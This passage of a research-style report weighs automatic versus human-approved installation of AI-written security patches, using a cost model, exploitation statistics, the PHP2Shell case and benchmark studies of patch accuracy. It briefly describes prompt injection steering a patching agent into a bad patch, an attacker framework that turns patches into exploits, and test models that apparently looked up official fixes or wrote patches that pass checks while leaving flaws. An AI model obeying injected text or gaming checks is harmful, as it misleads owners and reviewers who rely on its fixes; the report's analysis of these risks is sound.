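Someone might also tamper with the patching tool. Schneier expects attackers to try to corrupt the output of defensive AI systems, for example by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model will read. It isn't clear that anyone will ever solve this. An agent with permission to install its own patches would be an attractive target, and an attacker who could influence it might make it write a bad patch for the flaw they wanted to exploit. An estimate of q from ordinary test cases wouldn't include this risk. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* advises organisations to limit what such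 tools can do and ideally to give them access only to a test or development environment.

Requiring approval makes sense if many patches are bad and the approver catches most of the bad ones, so this view depends on the patch error rate and the catch rate, s. People tend to argue about the error rate without questioning the catch rate.

Anthropic's practice shows why the catch rate deserves more attention. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, has become the main reviewer of the company's code as well as its main author. Engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and they still own the final approval. Since nobody reads eight times as much code with the same care, they are probably approving much of it based on an AI review. If so, the catch rate depends heavily on whether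 the AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI author.

### Letting the risk decide

Another option is to decide in advance which patches may go live automatically and have people review the rest, because a single rule for every patch handles some cases badly. If every patch needs approval, an engineer can spend an afternoon on a fix to the canteen's menu page, and if none does, a model can change the software that runs an intensive care ward without review. Much of the practical advice recommends sorting patches this way, though people disagree about how to do it.

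Some would decide whether a patch needs approval by how much damage a mistake could do. Software Analyst's *Agentic Remediation* suggests starting with human-reviewed AI fixes on lower-risk systems and expanding once the results are good. In TechNadu's *AI Runs Fast But Humans Steer*, an interviewee from the team behind Mayhem, an automated security-testing tool, says that humans should decide what the AI may do alone and that it should request approval before doing anything critical, because people are ultimately responsible for the outcome. That reason would still apply if models became more accurate than reviewers, and the cost model does not include it.

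Organisations can also sort patches by the quality of the evidence for them. An article in Intelligent CISO, a magazine for security executives, calls autonomous repair the only way to deal with the number of flaws AI is finding, but recommends that organisations choose carefully which flaws to patch this way and test the reliability of patches first. Richter (2026), in *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, similarly requires autonomous fixes to be transparent and verified.

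The Australian Cyber Security Centre bases its patching deadlines mainly on how exposed a system is to attack. It recommends patching an online service within two weeks, or within 48 hours if the vendor rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists. The normal deadline for an ordinary workstation's operating system is a month. Although the agency lets small businesses skip testing, the same guidance says that operators of critical infrastructure, such as industrial control systems, will most likely prefer manual patching and may find that applying a patch is riskier than leaving it out. In that case, it advises them to protect the system in other ways, such as monitoring the network or dividing it into segments.

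Sorting by damage and sorting by urgency can put the same patch in different groups. In SecurityWeek, Au proposes three groups, based on a recent directive from the US cyber agency CISA. Routine flaws go through standard automated patching. Flaws that attackers are already using against internet-facing systems get an emergency response, in which staff check for a break-in before patching. Au therefore assigns emergencies to people and routine flaws to machines, while someone who wants automatic patching when an attack is imminent would do the reverse. Au's check is reasonable because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, but the system stays vulnerable while staff carry it out.

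The model supports automation in both kinds of case, for different reasons. In an emergency, the exposure loss is large, which lowers q*. On an unimportant internal server, the exposure loss is tiny, so automation does little to keep attackers out and mainly saves reviewers' time. Suppose a bad patch there costs $1,000 and the exposure loss is $10. If review is free and perfect, q* is 99%, so the patch should wait. If review costs $500, q* falls to about 50%.

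Anyone who sorts patches by potential damage must estimate H, the bad-patch harm, before installing the patch. That estimate can be too low if a seemingly minor service supports an important one. Rik Ferguson of the security vendor Forescout, whom ITPro also interviewed, would reduce the harm as well as estimate it. He says the organisations that patch fast successfully have better-separated networks, so that each patch carries "manageable rather than existential operational risk". He says they also agree in advance how to decide on urgent updates, which would answer Whitmore's question.

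### What current tools do with a finished fix

The patch-writing tools from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub all propose fixes and let a person decide whether to accept them. The companies give different reasons for this, and some of those reasons would stop applying sooner than others.

Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the product page for its code scanner, says that every patch requires human review and approval. Because Claude can make mistakes, it says, customers should always review a patch before applying it, especially on critical systems. Anthropic also links the rule to its research on how capable systems can do useful work while people keep oversight. More accurate patches would weaken the first reason but not the second. For flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* commits the company to sending human-reviewed reports, with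 suggested fixes where possible, at a pace maintainers can handle.

OpenAI's *Codex Security* states that the tool does not change code automatically. The tool tests a suspected flaw in an isolated environment and proposes a patch, which the team can turn into a pull request, a proposed change that waits for someone to accept it. OpenAI recommends that teams put these pull requests through their normal review and also run its separate AI code reviewer on them, so that the fix doesn't break something else. The cloud version includes access to Daybreak Blue, part of the OpenAI effort that 1Password calls Project Daybreak, and the same rule against automatic changes applies there.

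OpenAI also works with the security firm Trail of Bits on fixing open-source software. *Patch the Planet* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a process in which a human expert reviews each flaw's severity and an engineer develops the patch with OpenAI's coding agent. In the first five days, the team filed 64 pull requests across 19 projects, and the projects had merged 37 patches. The others were not necessarily bad, since volunteer maintainers had little time to respond.

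When Google launched its patching tool, CodeMender, Google DeepMind (2025) said that human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project, as part of a "cautious approach" that put reliability first. In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that finds bugs in open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs. Google engineers still review the patches, but Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, call this "a temporary measure" for the beta phase. They say the review is there to reduce the burden on maintainers, many of whom have received AI patches that took more work to sort through than they were worth. If Google drops its review, each patch will still need a maintainer's approval, but maintainers will have one less reason to trust it.

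Google also sells CodeMender to businesses. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* describes how the tool tries to confirm a suspected flaw by exploiting it, then generates and tests a patch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, the customer receives the fix as a set of code changes to review, and a second language model checks whether the changes follow the organisation's rules and keep core functions working.

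GitHub offers two versions of its autofix tool. The more capable one usually writes a fix in two to four minutes, reruns the scan to confirm that the alert is gone, and opens a draft pull request, according to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026). The simpler one suggests a single fix "which you review and apply yourself" (GitHub, *About autofix for code scanning*). GitHub doesn't give a reason for the human step there, but it lists things the tool can't confirm. For example, the rerun uses a standard set of queries, so it can't show that a fix resolves an alert from a customer's own query.

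Tools that install finished updates, by contrast, increasingly do so without asking for approval. NHS Digital told health organisations in England that Microsoft was turning on hotpatch security updates by default from May 2026 for eligible Windows devices managed through its Intune service. But a person still has to approve a machine-written patch before it is accepted into the code. Anthropic can consistently recommend automatic updates and require approval for Claude's patches because installing a finished update and accepting a change to the code are separate decisions.

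The tools' defaults are weak evidence that approval is the cheaper choice for their customers. A customer will blame the vendor if its tool breaks a server overnight, but will probably blame its own slow process if attackers break in while a good patch waits for approval. The vendor therefore has more reason to fear a bad patch than a delayed one, and would probably keep the approval step even where removing it would save the customer money.

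### The four disputed quantities

Most of the disagreement is about the attack probability p, the patch error rate 1 - q, the bad-patch harm H and the catch rate s, any one of which can change the decision. Suppose a model's patch for the exposed server has a 25% chance of being a clean fix, close to the rate in the 1Password study. As before, bad patches leave the flaw open and review is free. The first row of the table uses the original figures, with a perfect reviewer, and each later row changes one of them.

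| Change | Cost of patching now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $112,500 | $100,000 | Wait |
| Attack probability rises from 5% to 10% | $187,500 | $200,000 | Patch now |
| Patch error rate falls from 75% to 50% | $75,000 | $100,000 | Patch now |
| Bad-patch harm falls from $50,000 to $25,000 | $93,750 | $100,000 | Patch now |
| Catch rate falls from 100% to 50% | $112,500 | $118,750 | Patch now |

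The two costs are fairly close in most rows, so an owner who misjudged one quantity wouldn't lose much by choosing wrongly. But errors in the same direction add up. If the attack probability is really 10% and the error rate 50%, waiting costs $75,000 more than patching now.

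## How likely an attack is while a fix is being reviewed

The attack probability p is easy to overestimate. It depends on the share of flaws that anyone ever exploits, how quickly attackers exploit them, and the chance that they break into one particular organisation. News stories mostly report the speed, which is alarming, but the other two numbers are usually small for an ordinary flaw.

### Most flaws never see an attack

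Google's threat intelligence group published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* in September 2026. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, a news story about the study, attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Greig also cites CISA's count of more than 67,000 new entries in the CVE catalogue by late September. By these figures, attackers exploited about 0.2% of the new flaws, or one in 475. CISA's count runs a few weeks longer than Google's, but that makes little difference to the result.

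CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) cites a higher count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who found that attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws identified by Berkeley researchers. Both counts miss attacks that nobody noticed, so the true share is higher by an unknown amount. It would have to be many times higher for most flaws to be exploited. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, also conclude from Microsoft's data that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws.

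AI has rapidly increased the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Exploited vulnerabilities rose from about 11 a month in 2025 to about 18 a month in 2026, which is a serious increase for defenders but still a tiny share of the total. In *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026), Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 complains that presentations to company boards often mistake the boom in AI vulnerability discovery for a boom in attacks. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked described attackers using AI in an operation.

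### How quickly attackers reach the flaws they use

Three security companies, Rapid7, CrowdSec and CrowdStrike, published figures on attack speed in October and November 2026. Pogorelec reports Rapid7's figures for the third quarter. CrowdSec's figures come from the 500,000 servers that share attack data with it. Lagonsin (2026) reports CrowdStrike's figures, which cover flaws with a public proof of concept (PoC), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*.

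| Company | Flaws in the sample | How soon attacks began |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity | 71% within a week of disclosure; three days on average |
| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws that attackers can reach over the internet | 36% within a day of publication, 63% within a week, 85% within 30 days |
| CrowdStrike | Exploited flaws with a public PoC | 91% within 48 hours; 35 minutes in the fastest case |

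All three are vendors, and customers who fear fast attacks are more likely to buy their products. Google sells security services too. But the numbers agree fairly well once you account for differences in what they measure, and there is no obvious reason to think the companies made them up. The bigger problem is that every sample contains only flaws that attackers exploited.

Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that among the exploited flaws that CrowdStrike observed and that had public PoC code, 91% were exploited within 48 hours. Retellings tend to omit that the figure covers only exploited flaws. Lagonsin, for example, writes that attackers exploited 91% of flaws with public PoC code within 48 hours, which sounds as if nearly every published PoC leads to an attack. If 5,000 flaws had public PoCs and attackers exploited 100 of them, 91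 within two days, those 91 would be 91% of the exploited flaws but under 2% of all flaws with public PoCs.

The percentages in CrowdSec's post are also easy to misread, because they cover only the flaws CrowdSec tracks. Among those, the share of newly announced flaws exploited within 90 days rose from 8% in late 2024 to 67% in the second quarter of 2026. The 67% involves only 42 flaws, while CrowdSec puts the number of new CVE entries this year at 9,000 to 15,000 a month.

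Still, attackers do move quickly, and AI is part of the reason. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes exploit_agent, the framework that turned patches into exploits by itself. Riley says that it compares popular web applications before and after every patch announcement, then automatically runs the exploits it drafts. Its operator doesn't have to notice a patch or decide whether it is worth studying. Google found data stolen from victims on the same server, so the operator had broken in somewhere. If attackers can read a patch, it is safest to assume that they may start analyzing it as soon as it is public.

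Attackers were already exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's printer management software as zero-days in late August. Once the flaws were public, researchers used language models to produce working exploits in less than a day. Four days after disclosure, attackers launched a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, probably also using AI-written exploits. In an example from Google, one group exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's software within four days, and five more groups did so within seven. A two-week review would have been far too slow in either case.

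### Why a fast attack can still be unlikely

Suppose there is a 0.2% chance that attackers ever exploit an average public flaw and, using Rapid7's figure, a 71% chance that they start within a week if they do. The chance that anyone anywhere attacks it during a one-week review of the fix is then 0.002 × 0.71, or about 0.14%.

That is still not p, because attackers may target other servers instead. Suppose that 5% of the organisations running the software, an invented figure, are breached that week if attackers are using the flaw. The table multiplies these figures together for the earlier server, where a breach costs $2,000,000 and a bad patch costs $50,000. It again assumes that review is free and perfect and that bad patches leave the flaw open.

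| | Average flaw | Flaw that attackers are sure to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers ever exploit it | 0.2% | 100% |
| Chance that they start within the week, if they do | 71% | 71% |
| Chance that they breach this server that week, if they start | 5% | 5% |
| p | 0.007% | 3.6% |
| Exposure loss | $142 | $71,000 |
| q* | 99.7% | 41% |

Both columns assume that most exploited flaws are attacked within a week, but they differ in whether this flaw is one of the few that attackers want. As a result, an unreviewed patch has to be almost certainly right in the first column, while a patch that is right half the time is good enough in the second.

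The 5% is the least well-supported number in the calculation, and an owner has little evidence for choosing a better one. Knowing that a campaign hit hundreds of organisations doesn't help much without knowing how many others ran the software and escaped. The chance of an attack also depends heavily on the kind of system. Of Rapid7's 43 flaws, 34 needed neither a login nor any action by a user, so an attacker could try them on any machine within reach. Attackers will probably try a flaw like that on a server that runs popular software on the open internet. They may never try it on a server on an internal network unless they are already inside.

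An attempted attack may not succeed, and the first attempt anywhere may come long before the first one on a given server. For example, CrowdSec saw 887 internet addresses attacking React2Shell, a flaw it calls the behemoth of the year, in the first four days and almost 445,000 over the next nine months. The busiest day was the eighth after publication. Someone who patched a React2Shell server on day 3 did so after the first attack but before nearly all the attack traffic.

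Such attacks may also spread to smaller targets. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports that Moody's expects AI to make small and mid-sized companies more worthwhile to attack, because each attack costs less. CrowdSec predicts the same. If they are right, the values in the third row of the table will rise for organisations that attackers previously considered not worth the effort.

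### How long patching takes, and how much of that is approval

Defenders are much slower than attackers. Moody's found that defenders took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days to patch the rest. Its February 2026 data come from the security ratings company Bitsight and cover flaws disclosed in the previous two years.

Verizon's annual breach report tracks how organisations patch the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue flaws affecting them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably leaves out the many flaws that nobody finished patching, so it is probably too low. The vendor Qualys contributed over a billion patching records, according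 to Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so that surge can't explain why defenders fell further behind in 2025.

The gap between 87 days and three days supports unreviewed patching only to the extent that patches spent the 87 days waiting for approval, and neither Moody's nor Verizon's figures show that time separately. At the Australian health agency, staff spent little of the wait examining patches. Other organisations may not have known they had the software.

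Using the whole patching delay instead of the approval delay badly distorts the decision. Suppose the exposed server, with its attack rate of 0.37% a day, takes 87 days to patch, and ten of those days are approval. The chance of a breach over 87 days is about 27%. Using that as p in the formula gives a q* of 8%, which would justify installing almost any patch. But without approval the server still waits 77 days, with a 25% chance of a breach. Skipping approval therefore lowers the chance of a breach by only about 2.7 percentage points, and using that as p gives the correct q* of 48%.

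These figures also describe updates that a vendor has already released. If a company's AI tool fixes a flaw in the company's own code, the company may be able to install the patch in minutes, so approval could account for nearly all of the delay. Outsiders may also not know about the flaw, which would make p lower to begin with.

### Scores that predict exploitation

The likelihood of an attack can be estimated for each flaw instead of assumed to be average. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, runs a free service called the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). It gives each published CVE entry a probability that someone will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days, and it updates the scores daily. A machine-learning model trained on records of past exploitation calculates the scores from facts such as the vendor, the type of flaw and whether exploit code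 is public.

An EPSS score must be adjusted for the length of the review and for the chance of a breach at this organisation before it can serve as p. If a flaw scores 20%, review takes 14 days and the risk is spread evenly over the month, the chance that someone exploits the flaw during the review is 1 - 0.8^(14/30), or about 10%. Multiplying by the invented 5% chance of a breach at this organisation gives a p of 0.5%, and q* is then 83%. Assuming an even spread understates the risk of waiting when a flaw is new, since the attack-speed figures suggest that much of the risk comes in the first few days.

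The developers of EPSS tested its 2023 version by flagging every flaw with a score above 36%. Attackers exploited 78.5% of the flagged flaws, but these were only 67.8% of all the flaws they exploited, so the test missed about a third. That is still a good result for forecasting something so rare. It may not hold for 2026, when AI is finding different kinds of flaws and attackers can write exploits more easily than when the model was trained.

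Sanabria, a security commentator, cites research by the company Root Evidence suggesting that proof-of-concept exploits on sites such as GitHub are a poor guide to whether criminals have a working exploit. A score that rises whenever someone uploads exploit code could therefore overstate the likelihood of an attack when the code doesn't work.

EPSS has a more basic limitation for machine-written patches because it scores only published flaws. A flaw that an AI tool has just found in a company's own software has no score, and neither does one that maintainers are still fixing in private. The owner then has to judge the likelihood of an attack from the system's exposure, how hard the flaw was to find and whether there are signs that someone is already using it.

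### Publishing the fix gives the flaw away

The attack rate also depends on what the defenders do. In an open-source project, merging a patch before users can install it reveals the flaw to attackers, and opening a public pull request reveals it even earlier.

The earlier web server shows the effect. Suppose the attack rate is 0.01% a day while the flaw is secret and 0.37% a day once the fix is readable. These are the hospital's chances of a breach between day 11, when the AI wrote the patch, and the end of installation, 28 days after the release, if the patch is a clean fix:

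| What the maintainers do | Days secret | Days public | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge on day 18, release on day 25 | 7 | 35 | 12.2% |
| Merge at once, release on day 25 | 0 | 42 | 14.4% |
| Review in private, then merge and release on day 25 | 14 | 28 | 10.0% |
| Merge and release at once | 0 | 28 | 9.8% |

Letting the patch merge without approval makes the hospital less safe if the release still comes two weeks later. Releasing at once is the best option in the table, but two weeks of private review add only 0.2 percentage points to the hospital's risk, a small increase for a chance to catch a bad patch. A bad patch would do extra damage here. If the project released the fix that refused only names of 300 characters or more, attackers could see exactly which lines to look at, while users who had installed it would wrongly think they were safe.

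The case for private review depends on the flaw staying secret. If attackers' AI tools would probably find it anyway, the days before it becomes public might be as dangerous as the days after. With a rate of 0.37% throughout, private review would give a 14.4% chance of a breach, compared with 9.8% for immediate release. A company patching its own website faces less risk, because outsiders usually can't read its code and installing the patch closes the hole immediately.

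### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on roughly 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, says that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024 that looked impossible to exploit, and that nobody fixed them. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also says that the maintainers knew. In 2026 the security company Calif used AI to build working exploits, and two old bugs that an attacker could use to take over a server became an emergency called PHP2Shell.

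The people who knew about the flaws then did roughly what the private-review row recommends. They worked with the biggest web hosts for months so that fixes could reach a large share of the world's servers before attackers could read the patch. Whittaker says the flaws largely stayed secret, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the public fix. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the bugs themselves.

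On the evening of 20 October, PHP's maintainers told users to prepare for an urgent update. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) quotes Joviane Jardim of the security company Detectify, who complained that the flaws had become public before the fix. Jardim expected attackers to list every PHP server they could find and compare the old code with the new as soon as the update came out. Several governments took websites offline before the update was released, and Nintendo and other organisations shut services down while they dealt with the flaws.

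The fixes came out on 21 October. Krebs (2026) reports in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that the internet company Cloudflare put filters in place at 3:02 UTC that morning to block attack traffic for its customers. Attack attempts were widespread within hours. The security company watchTowr saw attackers trying various AI-written tools, but none had succeeded by the time Greig wrote.

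Greig's story also says that most attackers can now create a working exploit in under an hour with AI. This was badly wrong for PHP. In the second week, Sanabria thought none of the publicly available exploits worked, and knew of successful attacks only on decoy servers that researchers had set up. Calif and Trail of Bits apparently had working exploits and kept them private. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* gives the same account. Ferreira's headline in early November described the exploit as ravaging servers, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

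By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of mass break-ins is weak evidence that it had, because the response helped prevent them. Large hosts had patched early, filters blocked many attempts, and some sites couldn't be hacked because they were offline. Luck also helped, since the bugs were unusually hard to exploit. Nobody can tell from the outcome how many breaches there would have been if every site had spent two weeks reviewing the update.

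The PHP case also shows a weakness in the attack-speed figures, which mostly count attempts because attempts are much easier to detect than successful attacks. By the standards of those tables, attackers reached the PHP flaws four days before disclosure, as early as in any recorded case where they didn't have a long head start. Yet a typical site turned out to have a low chance of being breached in the following week.

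According to Jardim, about half of all PHP sites had no decision to make, because they ran versions older than 8.2, which had no fix. Owners of newer sites had to decide on 21 October without knowing what would happen by the end of the month. Suppose one of them thought there was a 50% chance that a working exploit would spread within a week, and a 20% chance of a breach if it did. Then p is 10%. For a site with the invented server's costs, q* is 20%, so a patch was worth installing only if it had more than a 20% chance of closing the flaw. The official update, which experienced people had spent months preparing, surely met that threshold, and a patch that the owner's own AI tool had written overnight might have too.

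## How often automated patches are wrong, and in what way

During the PHP emergency, a patch from the site owner's own AI tool needed a better than 20% chance of closing the flaw to be worth applying. Published success rates for AI-written patches range from 26% to 96%, so almost any of these rates would have been high enough. The rates are much less useful to an owner whose threshold is 60% or 90%. Much of the variation comes from how hard the flaws were to fix and how strictly the researchers checked the patches.

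An owner wouldn't install a patch that failed to build or left the PoC working, so the most useful estimate of q is the share of clean fixes among patches that have passed some automatic checks. The headline figure in many studies is the share of all attempts that succeeded, which is lower.

### Six difficult flaws

The most quoted low figure comes from the FLAWED ("fix-like artifacts with embedded defects") study by Mierczuk and colleagues, which 1Password published in August 2026 and revised in October. The team chose six flaws in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser and the Exim mail server. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the fixes in training. The team also required each official fix to change several files, functions or code paths, which ruled out simple repairs.

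Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 each wrote 540 patches per flaw, 20 for every combination of three setups and nine prompts. Depending on the setup, the model had one attempt, could revise its patch after a validator had tested it, or could explore the code freely. Some prompts deliberately gave wrong information about the cause or the fix. The team excluded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix, and sorted the other 6,080 into five classes.

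| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Closes the flaw and changes nothing else | 26.0% |
| Closes the flaw but wrongly changes behaviour | 20.1% |
| Leaves the flaw open | 53.9% together with the two classes below |
| Closes the flaw but adds a new one | |
| Leaves the flaw open and adds a new one | |

1Password says the clean-fix rate was 31% when the prompt contained only carefully checked, correct guidance, though the researchers had expected a rate above 67%. Incorrect guidance cut the rate to 15%. An owner's estimate of q should therefore depend partly on who diagnosed the flaw, since a confident but mistaken bug report can halve the chance of a good patch.

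More than a third of the patches that closed a flaw were fragile, because they blocked the route to the dangerous code but left the code itself in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI features into Java programs, user input could reach a component that evaluates it as an expression. Both models often sanitized certain input characters, but the proper fix was to replace the component with a restricted one. If clean fixes were fragile at the same rate, about 17% of all the patches were both clean and robust.

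There are good reasons not to use 26% as the value of q. 1Password ran the tools on default settings, which meant medium effort for ChatGPT, and capped costs. After feedback, it conceded that these constraints may have limited what the tools could produce. The average also includes patches that the model wrote in a single attempt without being able to test them, and patches written from misleading prompts. Most importantly, the 6,080 patches covered only six flaws, so they provide little evidence about others, and the clean-fix rate varied considerably even among the six.

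The grading was weak too. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, points out that the models being tested also graded the patches, and that their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, the official fix used as the grading reference contained an off-by-one bug, which the maintainers corrected one commit later. Of 783 AI patches for that flaw, 248 had the same bug, and the graders caught it in 24. If they counted all of the other 224 as clean fixes, removing those from the count would lower the overall clean-fix rate from 26.0% to 22.3%.

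The charge of disinformation is overblown, since the researchers described these grading failures in their own paper, but the technical criticisms are fair. Flyingpenguin also quotes a rate of 65.0% with correct guidance, more than double the 31% in the current version. The 31% is more consistent with an overall average of 26%. But if the true figure is nearer 65%, FLAWED mostly measures the effect of giving a model bad instructions.

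### Stopping one crash

In *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), stopping the PoC is the easy part of patching a flaw. *PatchBench* gave 11 agents 213 flaws from 32 projects written in C or C++. An agent is a model plus the software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. Each agent received the code, a PoC, a crash report and the tools to build the program.

To check whether a patch fixed the whole flaw, the researchers used fuzzing, which automatically generates many varied inputs. They kept the inputs that triggered the same flaw and tried them on the patched program. They also ran harmless inputs and compared the results with those of a reference fix they had checked by hand. Finally, they ran the project's own tests.

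| Agent | Stops the original PoC | Stops related inputs too | Also keeps intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Raising Codex's budget from $5 to $25 per flaw increased its success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%. A manual review found that 7.1% of its patches that passed the full set of checks still left part of the underlying fault in place, which puts Codex's true success rate at about 55%.

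One of Shen and colleagues' examples is mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and its virtual machine carries them out. When a function call has up to 14 arguments, the compiler puts each argument in its own slot. With 15 or more, it packs them into a list in a single slot. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to determine which arrangement applies.

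The flaw appears when a program makes an assignment with 13 ordinary arguments, one named argument and the value to assign, 15 in total. The compiler should pack the arguments into a list, but one line compares the number of ordinary arguments with 14 instead of 13, so they stay in separate slots. Because the total is 15, the virtual machine treats whatever is in the first slot as a list. If it isn't one, the machine reads memory it shouldn't and crashes.

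The maintainers corrected the comparison in the compiler. The agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash occurs, that the first slot holds a list. This stops the PoC, which assigns to part of a string. But several other routines read arguments the same way without the check, so a similar assignment to part of an array still reads out of bounds. And if the first argument happens to be a list, the check passes and the virtual machine uses that list's contents as the full set of arguments, so the program produces a wrong answer without an error.

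Agents often patch the place where the program crashed. On an older benchmark, SEC-bench, the official fix for 92 of the 300 flaws was outside the functions named in the crash report. In 64% of those 92 cases, Codex still changed one of the named functions, and its patch stopped the proof of concept.

Shen and colleagues also cite an audit in which 16% to 38% of patches that had passed every automatic check were wrong. The audit comes from *SoK* (2026), which analyses the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which teams built systems that find and fix flaws by themselves. Two experts read 53 Claude Code patches that had built successfully, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests, and judged 20 of them (38%) wrong. The 16% rate was for the system that Team Atlanta entered in the contest. Some entries did far worse, and in two of them fewer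 than a third of the patches were right, probably because of their strategies for submitting patches.

These audit figures are from 2025, but they are close to what an owner needs because they exclude patches that automatic checks would have rejected. The comparable error rate for Codex in *PatchBench*, counting only patches that stopped the PoC, is about 39%.

### Tests that the maintainers wrote

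Another way to judge a patch is to check whether it does what the project's developers wanted. When developers fix a flaw, they often add a test for how the program should behave afterwards. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects where the fixes came with such tests, hid the tests from the models, and ran the tests on the AI patches.

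| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes the older tests | Passes the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The older tests barely distinguish these models. The maintainers' tests show real improvement between generations, but a third of the Opus patches that stopped the PoC still failed them.

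A bug in PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two ends, shows how that happens. PHP gives each type of data a number: 5 for a decimal, 6 for a string of text and 7 for an array. The faulty code checked whether both ends were text by adding their type numbers and comparing the total with 12, the sum for two strings. The PoC, range(9.9, []), supplies a decimal and an empty array, whose type numbers also add up to 12, so PHP tried to read text that wasn't there and crashed.

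PHP's developers replaced the addition with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch could raise an error whenever either end of the range isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept range(9.9, '0'), convert the text to a number and return a list of numbers. The defensive patch rejects that call, and only the developers' new test reveals the mistake.

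A wrong patch can pass these tests. A patch can also fail them for breaking a project's conventions, which may matter to the maintainers but doesn't harm anyone running the software, so an operator might call some of the failing patches clean. Le and colleagues warn that their pass rates don't generalise to bugs at large.

Small details of the setup also change the results. Telling the model how to build and test the C and C++ projects raised the share of patches that stopped the proof-of-concept exploit from 72% to 92%, but raised the share that passed the maintainers' tests only from 28% to 36%. A vendor could advertise a 20-point improvement by adding a few lines to the prompt, even though most of the additional patches would still not do what the maintainers intended.

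### How the wrong patches fail

The most detailed count of errors is in Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*. The Georgia Tech team ran ten agent setups on the contest's 63 flaws and read all 630 resulting patches. They found that 145 had passed every automatic check but were wrong. Some of these appear in more than one row of the table.

| What was wrong | Patches | Example |
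|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | Adds a correct check but then returns early and skips later steps |
| Treated the symptom | 38 | Enlarges a buffer and leaves the wrong length calculation alone |
| Guard too weak or missing | 28 | Limits memory requests but still allows enormous ones |
| Trusted the wrong data | 15 | Relies on a packet length that the attacker supplies |
| Chose the wrong defence | 15 | Allows some protocols in a lookup feature that should be off |
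| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | Reasonable but imperfect |

Other studies found much the same errors in different proportions. In *PatchBench*, half of the Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed a later check added a guard near the crash. A few agents removed the affected feature. One dealt with an overflow in nDPI, a tool that identifies network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

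Automated patches seldom seem to add new flaws. On average, 95.7% of those in *PatchBench* caused no new memory errors on harmless inputs, though harmless inputs are not a hard test. The original FLAWED paper reported that 4.5% of patches added a vulnerability, but that figure is too low because its graders missed the off-by-one bug.

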